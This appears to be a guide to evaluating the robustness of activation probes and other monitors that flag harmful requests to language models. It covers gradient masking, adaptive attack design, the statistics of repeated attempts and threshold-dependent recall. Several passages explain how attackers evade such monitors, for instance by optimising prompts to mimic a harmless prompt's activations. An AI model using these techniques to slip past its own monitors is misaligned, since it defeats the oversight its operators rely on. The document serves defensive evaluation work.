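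A linear probe with large weights can accidentally block a gradient-based attack. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions and class means at ±2, multiplying every weight by 1,000 leaves all verdicts and margins the same but raises a typical harmful score from 2 to 2,000. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17, so the computed gradient is zero and the attacker's search never leaves its starting point.

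| Longest step allowed | Evasion with the best possible step | Evasion with the best of 10,000 random steps | Evasion found by the blocked gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 99.997% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

An evaluator who ran only the gradient search would conclude that the probe withstands steps of length 6. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and dividing its outputs by a constant made the search work.

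The table shows several of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list:

- Random search finds successful changes where gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% with no limit on size.
- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that sees only the classifier's outputs does better than one that also uses its gradient.

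None of these should happen if the gradient attack works. A larger limit includes every change that a smaller one allows, and an attacker with no limit can replace the activation with one from a harmless prompt. For a monitor, the test without a size limit should count only evasion, because the model may not give the harmful answer after such a large change. Finding none of these signs doesn't prove that the gradient is useful.

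Linear probes are also convenient for checking attack code. The distance from an activation to a linear probe's decision boundary is known exactly, so a working search should find a successful step of that length and none shorter. An evaluator can run the code on a linear probe before running it on the non-linear classifier under test. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend trying any new attack on systems known to be weak.

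### Attack the whole system

Carlini and colleagues start from the threat model and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since designs leak. A defence may keep a small secret if the owner can easily replace that secret and an attacker can't extract it by sending queries. The secret key in Aremu and colleagues' watermark is hard to replace, because a new direction requires fine-tuning the model again.

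They then ask the evaluator to try to break this particular defence. If the builder used one attack in training, the evaluator needs others, because the classifier may have learned to resist only that one. The evaluator should also double the number of search steps and check that this doesn't raise the attack's success rate. On small photographs, gradient attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks that use only the model's outputs can need over 100,000 queries.

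An evaluation that uses several attacks should combine their results request by request. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, attack A gets numbers 1 to 40 past the monitor, B gets 31 to 70 and C gets 61 to 90. No single attack succeeds on more than 40%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90%.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend using the simplest attack that could work and aiming it at either the whole defence or a part whose failure alone would defeat it. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, that part is the probe, because the cascade never passes prompts with low probe scores to the language model.

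Another recommendation is to choose an objective that measures success properly. An attacker on a monitored model might search for a prompt that minimises the probe's score plus a penalty for refusal. Suppose the probe flags scores above 0:

| Candidate prompt | Probe score | Refusal penalty | Simple sum | Sum that ignores scores below 0 | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6 | 5 | −1 | 5 | No, the model refuses |
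| Second | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The simple sum favours the failed attack because it keeps rewarding lower scores after the prompt has evaded the probe. Counting only the part of the score above 0 fixes this. Testing a monitor that stops a reply after one flagged token requires a similar correction, because the attacker has to reduce the highest score in the reply, not the average.

Tramèr and colleagues also got past many detectors by imitating a natural input from another class. For an activation classifier, the evaluator would choose a harmless prompt and search for an attack that produces nearly the same activation at the layer the classifier reads. If the match is close enough, a probe and an anomaly detector at that layer will both let the attack through. Matching the activation may also stop the model from answering the harmful request, so the evaluator still has to check whether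 the reply is harmful.

The evaluator should also attack a version of the system without the defence. If the attack fails on that version too, the attack is broken, or something other than the defence is stopping it. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release code and trained models so that others can repeat these tests. When Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from 2018, rebuilding them took five times longer than evaluating their security.

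### What a standard attack suite adds

A standard suite of attacks gives every defence the same minimum test and prevents some evaluator mistakes. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, the suite RobustBench uses, combines two versions of projected gradient descent with FAB, another gradient attack, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

The gradient searches choose their own step size. They start with steps twice as long as the allowed change, and check progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, the search halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One of them also uses a loss that can't saturate when someone rescales the outputs. In its basic form it is

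−(z_y − highest other output) / (highest output − third-highest output)

where z_y is the output for the correct class. Multiplying all outputs by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss doesn't change. But the formula needs at least three classes. For a probe that has only two, the evaluator can use the raw score instead.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 classifiers. They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench also publishes the best known accuracy of each defence next to its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The additional figure matters because a tailored attack can find weaknesses that AutoAttack misses, and Tramèr and colleagues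 argue that nobody can automate such attacks.

AutoAttack makes small changes to lists of numbers, so it suits attackers who supply images or vectors, but it can't rewrite a prompt. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial research on language models is making no progress, and that the problems it studies are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than small changes to images. An evaluator of a text monitor therefore has to spend more effort defining success and designing attacks.

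### What zero successes can prove

If n independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts, this limit is about 0.1%, because if the success rate were 0.1%, all 3,000 would fail with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

A rate of 0.1% still leaves a persistent attacker with good odds. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

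1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator must show that the chance per attempt is at most about 0.005%. This takes roughly 58,000 test attempts, all of which must fail.

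Success rates also differ between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The distributions in the table below all have a mean of 0.1% but differ in spread.

| Success rates across requests | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts at one random request | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts, each at a new request |
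|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every request | 63% | 63% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 99.9 | 21% | 63% |
| 10% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 63% |

In the last row, most requests are safe, but an attacker who picks a vulnerable one is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts at each of three requests has a 97% chance of choosing only safe ones. All 3,000 attempts would then fail, but the bound of 0.1% would be unjustified because the attempts are not independent samples of all requests. Testing many requests with fewer attempts each would give a better estimate of the average, while repeated attempts at each request show how the risk grows with the number of attempts.

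These formulas don't bound the success of an attacker who learns from failures, because that attacker's later attempts are more likely to work. Anthropic's testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but for the same reason this can't simply be treated as a rate of 1 in 198,000. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends fixing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the success rate at each, with confidence intervals. The evaluator should also state how similar the attempts were and whether testing stopped after a success.

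The definition of success can matter as much as the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals, using no attack-specific prompt and relying on the ordinary randomness of the model's replies. An informal manual count found at least one success for about 42% of the goals. Other evaluation procedures gave very different rates for the same results. The paper recommends defining harm more specifically, and an evaluator should settle that definition before counting successes.

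### Fix the false positive rate before measuring recall

A builder can raise recall under attack just by lowering the threshold, as the table shows for the worked example. In that example, the attacker takes steps of length 1 or 2 against w.

| False positive rate | Recall without attack | Recall, steps of 1 | Recall, steps of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 46% | 14% |
| 1% | 95% | 75% | 37% |
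| 10% | 99.7% | 96% | 76% |

The same probe, attacked with the same steps, could be reported as having 96% recall or 46% recall, depending on the threshold. The threshold that gives 96% would produce 100 times as many false alarms. AUROC does not show the damage clearly, because steps of length 1 lower it only from 0.998 to 0.983.

The evaluator should set the threshold on one collection of harmless inputs, measure the false positive rate on another, and keep the threshold fixed for every attack. Measuring a low rate precisely requires a large collection. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 independent harmless inputs, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. For defences that can reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on ordinary data. A monitor's builder can plot recall against the false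 positive rate with and without the attack.

### Can probes be both more robust and easy to break?

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that white-box attacks could reduce the recall of activation monitors to zero in some settings. Some probe designs were more robust, and evasion reduced the model's ability on a hard task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero rates for most of them.

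*Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports more favourable results for probes, finding them competitive with strong text classifiers on accuracy and better at withstanding adversarial pressure at all levels of access.

These findings are compatible because *Activation Monitoring* compares two kinds of monitor, while Bailey and colleagues show how badly an activation monitor can fail under a strong attack. The invented figures below illustrate this.

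| What the attacker can do | Probe's recall | Text classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Send text, with no copy of the monitor | 90% | 70% |
| Send text, after practising on a copy | 40% | 20% |
| Use the model's and monitor's gradients to optimise the attack | 2% | 0% |

In this example, the probe is more robust at every level of attacker access, but almost useless at the last one. Two studies that give the attacker the same access can also reach different results if one runs an existing attack and the other designs a new one for the monitor.

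A builder should rely on results for the kind of attacker the system will face. If a company keeps its model and probe private and most attackers can only send text, white-box tests assume a stronger attacker than the system will usually face. They become more relevant if the company uses an open model, which attackers can copy. If outsiders can supply vectors or retrain the model, white-box tests are the right ones. In all these cases, the builder still needs to measure the probe's recall directly, even if the probe compares well with text classifiers.

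*Activation Monitoring* also reports that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors. This supports using both, but the evaluator still has to attack the combined system.

### What a credible report states

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. For an activation classifier, a report that supports a claim of robustness should state:

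1. The attacker's goal, knowledge and access, including any secret the defence relies on and how its owner would replace it.
2. The version of the language model and classifier tested, including the layers read, the rule for combining token scores and every other stage of the system.
3. What counts as a successful attack, who or what judged the replies, and how often that judge was wrong on a sample checked by people.
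4. The threshold, the false positive rate, and the source and number of the harmless inputs used to measure it.
5. Recall at that threshold with and without attacks, alongside the rate at which attacks both evade the monitor and obtain a useful harmful reply.
6. The attacks tried, their settings, and how the evaluator changed each one to exploit this classifier. This includes failed attacks.
7. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded.
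8. For attackers who supply images or vectors, success rates at increasing sizes of change, together with the results of random search and of an attack with no size limit. A linear probe's margins should be in the report too.
9. For attackers who send text, the number of requests, the attempts at each, success rates at attempt limits chosen in advance, and confidence intervals. The report should say whether the attacker learned from earlier attempts.
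10. Evidence that the attacks work, such as their success on an undefended version and the effect of doubling the search effort.
11. Who ran the tests, how much time and computation they had, and whether outsiders can repeat the work using the code and trained classifier.
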